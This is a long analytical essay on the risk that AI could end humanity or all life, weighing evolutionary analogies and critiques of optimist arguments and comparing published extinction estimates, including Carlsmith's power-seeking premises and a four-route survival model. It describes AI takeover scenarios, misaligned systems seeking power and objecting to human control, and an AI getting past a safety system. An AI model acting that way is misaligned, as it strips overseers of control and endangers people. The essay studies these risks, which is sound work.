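The conclusion follows from the premises, but the unstated premise is weak. None of the four ways of calling AI an extension of evolution supports it, because a tool can kill its maker, one lineage can wipe out another, partners can become parasites, and variation and selection produced smallpox.

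Other optimists start from nearly the opposite idea. Human Progress's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* contrasts AI, which people breed as they breed dogs, with the selfish creatures that natural selection tends to make. If this contrast is right, an evolutionary origin would be a reason to worry.

### Have the products of life preserved life?

The argument conflates what made a product, what the product does for its maker and how it affects everything else. For example, cyanobacteria released oxygen as waste, so it had no function for them, but it changed the whole planet.

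Before about 2.4 billion years ago, the air held at most around a hundred-thousandth of today's oxygen, according to *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics*. *Microbial Diversity and Sulfur Cycling in an Early Earth Analogue* reports that oxygen had reached 1 to 5 per cent of today's level by 2.1 billion years ago. That is at least a thousandfold increase in a gas that poisoned most of the microbes then alive. In *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, Algeo and Shen (2023) think this increase very likely caused a mass extinction, though they admit there is little direct evidence because microbes leave such a poor record.

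Oxygen eventually benefited life, though not the microbes it had killed. Trost, Gennis and colleagues (2025) found in *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* that the enzymes cells use to consume oxygen in respiration arose after oxygen levels rose. Animals now depend on the gas.

The mitochondrion, once an independent microbe, is a much better example for the optimists. Almost every complex cell now contains some form of it. *A mitochondrion-free eukaryote contains proteins capable of import into an exogenous mitochondrion-related organelle* notes that the rest of the cell makes more than 95 per cent of the mitochondrion's proteins. The cell and the mitochondrion have both benefited from this partnership for well over a billion years.

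Humans are also a product of evolution and share ancestors with other large animals, but this has not kept humans from harming them. Algeo and Shen connect the arrival of people with the loss of many large species in Australasia about 50,000 years ago, the Americas about 15,000 to 13,000 years ago, Madagascar about 2,000 years ago and New Zealand about 800 years ago. The species lost in New Zealand included the moa, a flightless bird that could stand taller than a person.

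The weaker claim that no product of life has ever ended all life is true, but it is little evidence that a self-maintaining machine industry would be safe. Every destructive product so far has been an organism or has come from organisms that needed other living things or were themselves hard to kill. Cyanobacteria, for example, could not have made the planet lifeless and gone on living there. A machine industry that maintained itself could end all life and keep running, which would make it the first product of life that didn't need life.

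### Three ways to destroy a species

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers made a better case in 2023, one that doesn't depend on where AI came from. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, they call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, though not impossible. They argue that natural selection very often leads species to cooperate, and that one species destroys another in only three ways: competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or changing its climate or habitat. They say none of these applies to AI today, because people supply its energy and chips, it cannot physically hunt anyone, and people decide how many data centres to build.

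Humans have used all three methods, and the mix has changed with their technology. According to Algeo and Shen, people caused extinctions mostly by hunting until about 250 years ago, and mostly by taking habitat since then. They expect climate change to wipe out many more species over the next century or two. AI's present abilities are therefore a poor guide to what it could do with different equipment.

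AI doesn't compete with people for resources on its own behalf today, but its owners can, as in Critch and Tsimerman's story of a robot economy that takes over farmland. As for hunting, Richards and colleagues accept that an AI in control of weapons of mass destruction could kill large numbers of people, but they think humans would have time to notice and object while governments were building such systems. They may be right that people would notice, but governments have built many weapons despite objections.

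The hardest case for them is environmental change, because of an example they bring up themselves. To show that intelligence doesn't decide which species survive, they point to the spread of plants on land, which may have caused the Late Devonian mass extinction roughly 370 million years ago and the loss of three-quarters of all species. Algeo and Shen explain how this could have happened:

- Larger roots broke up rock and soil.
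- Rain washed the nutrients into the sea.
- Algae bloomed on the nutrients.
- The water lost its oxygen, and marine animals died.

This explanation isn't certain, since nobody has found an important new group of plants appearing just before the worst of the deaths. But if it is correct, trees killed fish without competing with them, hunting them or having any intelligence. Richards and colleagues are right that being cleverer doesn't make a species destructive, but by the same reasoning an AI wouldn't need to be clever or hostile to be dangerous.

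Their main reassurance is that AI depends on people. They compare this with people's dependence on the plants that make oxygen, and expect a superintelligence to preserve humanity for the same reason. Yet people have cleared enormous areas of forest despite depending on plants for oxygen. Dependence would give a superintelligence a reason to keep as many people as it needs, which may be far fewer than are alive today. An economy that needed 10 million human workers, for example, would employ about one person in 800.

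Richards and colleagues also concede that if people fully automated mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and construction, a superintelligence might decide that humans were unnecessary. They think this is a long way off and that people would have a chance to intervene at each step. *A Response to the Richards et al.'s The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, by an undergraduate at Dartmouth College, replies that AI depends on people only for now, and that countries have reasons to give AI more authority over infrastructure if their rivals are doing so. People may see all these warning signs and still have a commercial or military reason to carry on.

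### When does a partnership last?

Biologists call a relationship that benefits both sides a mutualism. Cheats, which take without giving, threaten it because they keep the resources that giving would use. *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* (Shou, 2015) describes two mechanisms that hold cheats back. One is partner choice, in which cooperators prefer to interact with other cooperators. The other is partner fidelity feedback, in which the same partners interact repeatedly, so a cheat suffers as its victim weakens.

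A cell passes its mitochondria on to its daughter cells, so they do well only if the cell does. *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* points out that mitochondria stay cooperative largely through this feedback. Humans and AI systems don't reproduce together, so this protection is missing. People have some partner choice at present, because they can refuse to use or release an AI system that behaves badly.

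Cooperation can last without partner choice. Fungi on plant roots have traded phosphorus for the plants' carbon for more than 400 million years. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, Grasso, Ryan and colleagues (2025) simulated this trade without partner choice under 231 combinations of conditions. Stable mutualism evolved in 66 per cent of them, while others ended in parasitism or extinction. This supports Richards and colleagues' claim that cooperation is common, but the outcome depends on the conditions.

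In the model, both organisms need carbon and phosphorus, and each grows by the amount of whichever it has less of:

plant's growth = the smaller of (αX + εY) and (1 − γ)X

fungus's growth = the smaller of (1 − ε)Y and (βY + γX)

X is the size of the plant and Y is the size of the fungus. The plant gives away a share γ of its carbon, and the fungus gives away a share ε of its phosphorus. α is how well the plant can gather phosphorus for itself, and β is how well the fungus can gather carbon for itself. Both α and β run from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

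Suppose neither the plant nor the fungus can do the other's job, so α and β are both 0, and both start at size 1. Without trade, neither grows. If each gives half, both grow by 50 per cent a round and reach about size 58 after ten rounds. Suppose instead that the plant can gather all its own phosphorus, so α is 1. If it keeps giving away half its carbon, it still reaches only about 58. If it stops, it doubles every round and reaches 1,024, while the fungus gets no carbon and stops growing.

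Between these extremes, the equations limit what the plant can afford to pay. Alone, it grows by αX. With trade it can't grow by more than (1 − γ)X, so trade makes it better off only if:

γ < 1 − α

A plant that can do 90 per cent of the fungus's work itself gains from the partnership only if it gives the fungus less than a tenth of its carbon. Very roughly, the same would apply to an AI economy that traded with human workers. As machines took over more of the work, the share of output worth paying to humans would shrink, and human labour could become worth less than the cost of supporting people, as happened with working horses.

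Experiments with microbes fit this pattern. In *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature of a Microbial Cross-Feeding Mutualism*, Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues (2016) paired two strains of yeast that each supplied an amino acid the other needed. The amount of these amino acids in their surroundings determined whether the strains depended on each other, competed, or behaved like parasite and host, and in some conditions one drove out the other. In *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, bacteria that had needed each other evolved under stress to live independently.

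A newcomer can also replace an old partner. In *Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont*, Krüsemer, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) injected a grain beetle with a bacterium that its species doesn't normally carry. The new bacterium spread through the beetle's cells, passed to its offspring and eliminated the bacterium that had long helped to feed the species.

Even mitochondria are not completely safe. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* (Novák, Treitli and colleagues, 2023) reports no sign of a mitochondrion in the genes of three species of oxymonad, single-celled organisms that live in animals' guts. The group probably lost it about 100 million years ago. One of the mitochondrion's essential jobs is to assemble small clusters of iron and sulphur that many proteins need. According to *Fe–S cluster assembly in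 the supergroup Excavata*, the oxymonads' ancestors probably acquired bacterial genes for this job before losing the mitochondrion. A close relative still has both the bacterial genes and a reduced form of the mitochondrion.

This is the only complete loss that biologists know of, so a deep partnership can last a very long time. But the oxymonads got their replacement through a chance transfer of genes, whereas companies are trying to replace human labour on purpose.

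### Would machines need organisms to keep the planet cool?

Most arguments that AI would spare life because it depends on it apply only to humans and the species humans need. James Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis, made one that applies to organisms in general. The hypothesis holds that living things and the planet form a single system that keeps conditions suitable for life. In *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock predicted that self-sufficient electronic beings made of engineered materials, which he called cyborgs, would soon think thousands of times faster than people. He thought they would leave life alone because they would need it to keep the Earth cool.

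The argument goes through these steps:

1. The Sun is slowly getting hotter.
2. Living things keep the Earth cooler than it would otherwise be.
3. Electronic beings also need a cool planet.
4. So they have a reason to preserve living things.

Noema's *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* describes a simple computer model of the cooling, which Lovelock built with the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson. On an imaginary planet called Daisyworld, black daisies absorb light and white daisies reflect it. When the planet warms, white daisies spread and cool it. On Earth, plankton built shells out of carbon that would otherwise have stayed in the air as carbon dioxide, and the shells became chalk. Appleyard, who helped Lovelock write the book, also reports Lovelock's example of a conifer, which stays cooler than a slate roof on a hot day because it evaporates water.

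In *Gaia's Fever*, Lovelock sets the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet at an average of 47 °C, compared with about 15 °C today. Computer chips often run hotter than that, but his concern was that water vapour would then trap more and more heat until the Earth became like Venus, where electronics would not survive either. The exact figure is open to doubt, since Balbi and Lingam expect a moist greenhouse to begin at a temperature ten degrees higher.

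The weakest step in the argument is from needing a cool planet to needing organisms. White paint would cool Daisyworld as well as white daisies do. By the formula Balbi and Lingam use for waste heat, cooling the Earth from an average of 25 °C to 15 °C would require cutting the sunlight it absorbs by about 13 per cent, which a large enough sunshade in space could do. According to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, Lovelock's cyborgs would probably use other methods to cool the Earth as well as preserving organisms. If those methods worked well enough, the cyborgs would not need organisms to keep the planet cool.

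Lovelock himself also gave a reason to doubt this motive. He told an interviewer in Discover's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future* that cyborgs would think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, a century would feel like a million years, and Lovelock said cyborgs might not worry about the Sun overheating because it would seem unbelievably far off.

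His argument applies much better to plankton and trees than to people, who warm the planet more than they cool it. Lovelock told Appleyard that cyborgs would tolerate humans "because of the useful things we do", but he didn't name anything useful that only humans could do for the climate. In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, Lovelock (2020) says the cyborgs will need the organic world "initially at least". Although he thought the transition would be peaceful, he writes a few pages later that he expects the new age to mark the end of nearly four billion years of biological life on Earth.

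### Which kinds of dependence could robots remove?

AI depends on people today. An article on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, says that to exist on its own, AI would need robots to repair its hardware, recycle the materials and mine new ones, in an artificial ecosystem that could adapt to changing conditions. Living things, the article points out, have had billions of years to become robust. Inside every cell, vast numbers of molecular machines work in parallel and back each other up, and DNA stores a bit of information in fewer than 50 atoms. It is hard to imagine machines matching that soon.

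This is a good reason to expect self-sufficient machines to be difficult to build, but machines wouldn't have to match the biosphere to damage it. Human industry has cleared large areas of forest despite being much less robust than a forest. Even if life as a whole is tough, parts of it can still be destroyed.

| What AI needs | Who or what supplies it now | What could end the dependence |
|---|---|---|
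| Electricity | People who build, run and repair power stations and grids | Robots that could do the same work |
| Chips and other hardware | Miners, shippers, engineers and factory staff | Fully automated mines, transport and factories |
| Repairs | Human technicians | Robots that could also repair one another |
| New methods and designs | Researchers and engineers, with growing help from AI | AI systems that could do the research alone |
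| Money and legal permission | Owners, customers and governments | A transfer or loss of human control, which robots alone would not bring about |
| A cool planet | Plants, plankton and other organisms | Sunshades, other engineering, or a move into space |

Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that robotics was developing far more slowly than AI and would probably continue to, because software can improve and copy itself at digital speed while hardware can't. People would also keep some power as long as the supply chain wasn't fully automated. If robots did everything except one vital kind of repair, the people who did that repair could still stop the whole system. But this would protect only those people and whoever they chose to protect, and only until somebody automated that repair. AI systems that were good at engineering might help with that.

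### Competition between partnerships

A partnership between people and AI could benefit its members and still harm everyone outside it. In Scientific American, the evolutionary biologist Eliot Bush predicts that AI will spread by joining existing institutions instead of forming a separate robot civilisation. A company might have a human owner while machines run its operations and research. The owner would gain, but people who owned no AI might lose their jobs and become poor.

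Bush then imagines two countries run by AI, where people no longer contribute much to the economy. One devotes itself to its citizens' pleasure, while the other spends less on them and more on resources and technology. The second country grows more powerful, may conquer the first, and may eventually dispense with its own people.

The effect could be large even over a human lifetime. Suppose that both economies would grow by 10 per cent a year if they reinvested everything, but that one spends so much on its people that it grows by 5 per cent, and the other so little that it grows by 9 per cent. If they start at the same size, then after 50 years the stingier country is about six and a half times as large:

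(1.09 ÷ 1.05)⁵⁰ ≈ 6.5

Today's generous countries haven't been taken over by their neighbours, but their governments get much of their welfare spending back, because healthy and educated people work, pay taxes and serve in armies. In Bush's example, that return has disappeared. Treaties or a common defence might still protect the generous country, as they protect small countries now, provided that the stronger powers kept to them.

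Bush advises people to try to stay economically relevant. This is sensible but hard to follow, since a company that kept people in jobs that machines did better would be at a disadvantage in the same competition. He also hopes that people and machines could coexist, because new forms of life don't always remove the old ones. Bacteria carried on after animals evolved, and some now live in animals' guts. Machines don't need oxygen or organic food, so perhaps people could persuade them to mine the outer planets and leave the Earth alone. The comparison offers humans less hope, because bacteria survived by living almost anywhere and multiplying quickly, and humans can do neither. Many of the early animals Bush mentions also died out without descendants.

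### AI as humanity's successor

The idea that AI comes from life can also lead people to welcome the replacement of life. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described future machines as the children of human minds and expected them to outgrow and displace humans. Some effective accelerationists, members of an online movement that wants AI to develop as fast as possible, say they have no special loyalty to biological life so long as intelligence continues to spread. Lovelock called humans the parents of the cyborgs and thought people should be proud as well as sad to hand over to them. All of them see the end of humanity, and perhaps of biological life, as the next stage of evolution.

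This view combines a forecast that machines will replace humans, or organisms in general, with a value judgement that this would be acceptable, or even good. Landry's supporters believe something very like the forecast but want to prevent the replacement. Someone else could think machine successors would be wonderful but doubt that anyone will ever build them.

Evidence for the forecast cannot establish the value judgement. The philosopher David Hume complained in 1739–40 that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Evolution produced the malaria parasite as well as the human eye, but the parasite's success is no reason for doctors to stop treating malaria. If machines replaced people, that would show that machines were better at surviving and spreading in those conditions, not that the world had become better.

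Supporters can fill the gap by adding a moral premise, such as that intelligence or happiness is equally valuable in any material. That is a serious position, but evolution is not evidence for it. If happiness is what matters, the argument depends heavily on whether the machines feel anything. Even if they do, killing the people already alive would need a justification.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a different argument in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. He says that evolved creatures are reliably wary of rivals that exist alongside them, even similar ones, and reliably indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He thinks future AI systems are literally descendants. In the general theory of selection, as he understands it, a descendant is anything that an earlier thing causes and that resembles it, including in its tendency to produce more such things. Genes are only one way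 of doing this. By this definition, a novel is a descendant of its author, and pebbles that move because somebody kicked another pebble into them are technically descendants too, though not very valuable ones.

Hanson thinks advanced AI would be a much worthier heir than a pebble, because it would inherit human culture and could keep reproducing for a very long time. Readers of his essay objected that most evolutionary biologists use "descendant" to mean biological offspring, and that he hadn't explained why anyone should care about descendants in his wider sense. People love particular children and humanity in general, but they don't usually love whatever carries their influence furthest into the future, so defining AI as a descendant wouldn't make them love it.

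The division into rivals and descendants also fails once the AI exists, because an AI that shares the planet with living people can be both. Hanson says the descendants most worth indulging include those "who least hurt other descendants". An AI that killed everyone would fail that standard badly, because it would kill people's children too.

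## Where do the probability estimates come from?

No AI has wiped out a species, so nobody can work out the odds from past cases the way an insurer does for house fires. Every published figure rests on somebody's judgement. Some figures come from individuals who gave a number in a post or an interview, and others from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting tournaments, or calculations that split the question into steps. Two estimates can both be 10 per cent but refer to different events over different periods.

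### Personal estimates

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed his former colleague Jacob Coxon. Hubinger wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Financial Express notes that this was not an official Anthropic forecast, and that Hubinger thought the risk from today's models was low. He was worried about superintelligence, which he said researchers had no plan for aligning.

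The Los Angeles Times misstated the deadline almost immediately. The summary at the top of its article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives it as "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of ten, although the article itself gives the correct period.

Geoffrey Hinton then told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). He was endorsing a figure already in the news, so his remark shouldn't count as an independent estimate. Hinton had earlier said that anybody who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). His own guess at the time was 10 to 20 per cent.

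Other people's figures vary even more. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports the figure Dario Amodei gave in 2025. Neel Nanda and Geoffrey Irving gave theirs in a series of filmed interviews, which SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a press report for Marcus Williams's figure. The figures for Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, come from a list in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

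| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | Not stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction | Not stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years |
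| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% | "Doom" | Not stated |
| Yann LeCun | Less than 0.01% | "Doom" | Not stated |

Amodei's figure is higher than Hubinger's, but he may not be the more pessimistic of the two. His figure is the chance of things going really, really badly, which would surely include a permanent worldwide dictatorship that used AI to watch everybody, even if nobody died.

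Probability estimates vary with the outcome being estimated, as Paul Christiano's 2023 figures show. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. He put the chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete at 20 per cent, and the chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future within the same period at 46 per cent. Of these figures, *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists only the 46 per cent, beside other people's estimates for extinction.

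Yampolskiy's figure varies with the source. Scribner gives it as 99.99 per cent rather than 99.9, which lowers the chance of avoiding doom from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. A number this high without a deadline is also hard to compare with Hubinger's, because even a small constant yearly risk adds up to near certainty over a long enough period.

Suppose Hubinger's 10 per cent applied to every decade until 2100, about 7.4 decades away. The total would be:

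1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 0.54

That is a 54 per cent chance of extinction this century. Hubinger made no such claim, and the risk may well be concentrated in the years when companies first build a superintelligence. But comparing a figure for one decade with a figure for the century requires some assumption about how the risk is spread over time.

Williams's 70 per cent needs a different adjustment because it is a conditional probability. If regulation or a slowdown had even odds and would cut the risk to 10 per cent, the overall risk would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%, or 40 per cent. (The even odds and the 10 per cent are invented for the example.)

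### Surveys of AI researchers

A list of famous people's guesses mostly contains people who wanted to make their guesses public. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, writes instead to thousands of researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and in journals. It has done this four times:

| Survey | Respondents | Outcome | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Long-run effect on humanity is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |
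| 2022 | 738 | The same | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | The same as in 2023 | 10% |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which respondents estimated the probabilities of five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, was 20 per cent for an extremely good outcome and 5 per cent for an extremely bad one. Extinction was only an example of "extremely bad", so a respondent could also have had a lasting tyranny in mind. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* also reports a median of 5 per cent for an extremely bad outcome.

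In 2023 AI Impacts also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this wording and reports that 1,321 people answered, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a few very high answers raise it. For example, if five people answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 80 per cent, the median is 5 per cent but the mean is 19.6 per cent.

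AI Impacts gave other versions of the question to different respondents. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a new version with the words "within the next 100 years". *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the mean answer to this version as 14.4 per cent but calls it "extinction risk", leaving out disempowerment. Another version was specifically about humans being unable to control advanced AI. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that one version had a median of 10 per cent and the others 5 per cent. The higher figure was for the version about control, which is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways it could cause extinction or disempowerment.

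In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents to their 2023 survey, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

The newest survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but its answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

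The question about extinction or disempowerment kept its 2023 wording and still had no deadline. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, with 1,489 answers, 51 per cent of researchers put the probability at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

The median had therefore doubled in just over a year, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The mean is probably a better guide to how much opinion moved, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers like 5 and 10. If the share choosing 10 or above rises from just under half to just over half, the median jumps from 5 to 10 even if few people have changed their minds.

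These surveys can't tell us how likely researchers thought extinction was by itself, because the questions also cover other outcomes, such as disempowerment.

### The same question for other groups

The estimates depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put an adapted version of the 2023 question to the audience of a talk at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60 per cent band and the mean was 50.5 per cent. People who attend a talk about AI and extinction are likely to be worried about it already. The Harvard question was also worded slightly differently, and people chose from bands instead of writing a number.

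Before a 2026 summit for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, 59 attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25 per cent and their mean 34 per cent. Many of them had chosen their careers because they thought the risk was high, so these estimates too reflect the views of a particular community more than those of experts in general.

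*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports estimates from 241 language models from 33 developers, each given the AI Impacts question five times. The median was 10.0 per cent, and the middle nine-tenths of the models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower range than among human experts. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because language models learn from much of the same human writing, including articles about these surveys, and their estimates are therefore far from independent.

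Some surveys of "catastrophe" cover events much smaller than human extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk anonymously over three rounds, seeing each other's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion US dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005.

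### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, tried to improve on surveys by asking participants to defend their estimates. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other dangers, and 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic events.

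Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other. The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, so for questions about distant dates they rewarded participants for predicting how other participants would answer.

The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of humanity within five years. These were the medians for events that AI would cause by 2100:

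| Group | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

IDM puts the tournament's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI near 3 per cent, but that is the experts' median, and the superforecasters' median was about an eighth of it. Both groups thought a catastrophe was several times more likely than extinction, which fits RAND's finding that the last survivors would be the hardest to kill.

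All of these forecasts came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 the Institute gave 22 people who disagreed sharply several weeks to find out why. This time the question also included a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried group put the chance of such an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent, roughly 170 times lower.

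The Institute now regularly asks experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for forecasts about AI, and checks their accuracy as the forecast dates pass. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, says that in late spring 2026 the questions included the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population. Such a catastrophe could leave over seven billion people alive, so the answers can't be used as estimates of the chance of extinction.

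### Carlsmith's six premises

Another approach is to identify what would have to happen before a catastrophe. In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divided one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. He focused on AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what power would gain them.

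He gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened. The last column multiplies them together as they go:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
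| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Because the factors are multiplied, doubling any one of them doubles the result. For example, raising the probability that alignment is much harder from 40 to 80 per cent would alone bring the result to 10.3 per cent.

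The table makes disagreements easier to locate. Someone who thinks companies will find alignment fairly easy can object to the 40 per cent in the third row and accept the rest. But even split into six steps, the estimate still rests on Carlsmith's own judgement rather than on measurements.

Carlsmith estimated the chance that people would permanently lose control of their future. None of the steps mentions anyone dying, and machines that had taken control might or might not kill everyone. He also left out other routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI as a weapon.

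### Four ways to survive

Carlsmith started from how things could go wrong, but the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne started from how people might survive. Their paper, *AI Survival Stories*, begins with an argument that has two premises. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the authors describe two ways in which each could fail:

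- Technical plateau. Scientific barriers stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau. Humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Alignment. Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight. Some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

The three philosophers find a difficulty with each. A technical plateau would have to last despite huge investment and AI systems that help to improve AI. Even systems no cleverer than people might be dangerous if millions of them ran the economy and the armed forces. Countries and companies would have to agree to a ban that each would gain by breaking. Alignment has to overcome competition for resources and the AI's likely objection to human control, while oversight would have to become more reliable as systems grew more powerful.

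They compare the four stories to tossing up to four biased coins. Humanity survives as soon as one coin lands heads and is destroyed only if all four land tails:

P(destruction) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

Each s is the chance that one of the stories saves humanity, given that the earlier ones have failed. The authors work out the result for five imaginary people:

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
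|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies this factor to the chances of survival, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about 2.9 times the pessimist's (99.99 per cent against 34.4 per cent). The paper also puts the chance of destruction at between 24 and 81 per cent for a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between 5 and 25 per cent. The lower figure should be about 32 per cent, because 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32.

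Neither slip affects their main conclusion, which is that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They support this by asking what it would take to stay below 5 per cent. Someone who gives the two plateaus an 80 per cent chance between them still has a 20 per cent chance of extremely powerful AI. That person would need to be at least 75 per cent sure that alignment or oversight would then work:

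20% × (1 − 75%) = 5%

This is a useful test of consistency, but it can't show whether 75 per cent is too confident. Someone with good reason to expect oversight to work could accept all the arithmetic and still give a low figure. The authors consider the strong optimist's numbers inappropriate because of the difficulties they describe, so the 5 per cent figure is only as well supported as their case for those difficulties.

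The four chances also affect one another. In one of the authors' examples, a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, governments see no need for a ban, and in 2040 a more powerful AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. In this example, better oversight makes a cultural plateau less likely. The authors suggest that people should be ready to use accidents and near misses to win support for a ban. Because the chances are linked, nobody can raise the estimate for oversight and leave the others unchanged.

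Their 5 per cent and Carlsmith's are estimates of different things. Theirs covers the next few thousand years, while Carlsmith's stops at 2070. They count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. They don't count a world in which AI holds political power but leaves people free in their private lives, which Carlsmith might well have called an existential catastrophe.

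### From human extinction to the end of all life

None of these surveys, tournaments or calculations covers the end of all biological life, and no other published survey appears to either. The only figures for the fate of other species are the two personal guesses from the online discussion of nature's survival. Anyone who wants an estimate for all life therefore has to multiply one for human extinction by the chance that everything else dies too.

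The following example is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts with a 10 per cent chance that AI kills every human, a round number close to Hubinger's estimate. The 99 per cent is about what the more cautious person in that discussion gave, and the other probabilities are invented.

| How humans die | Chance that all other life also ends | Chance that AI ends all life |
|---|---|---|
| A pathogen that infects only humans | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
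| Industrial gases that overheat the planet | 1% | 0.1% |
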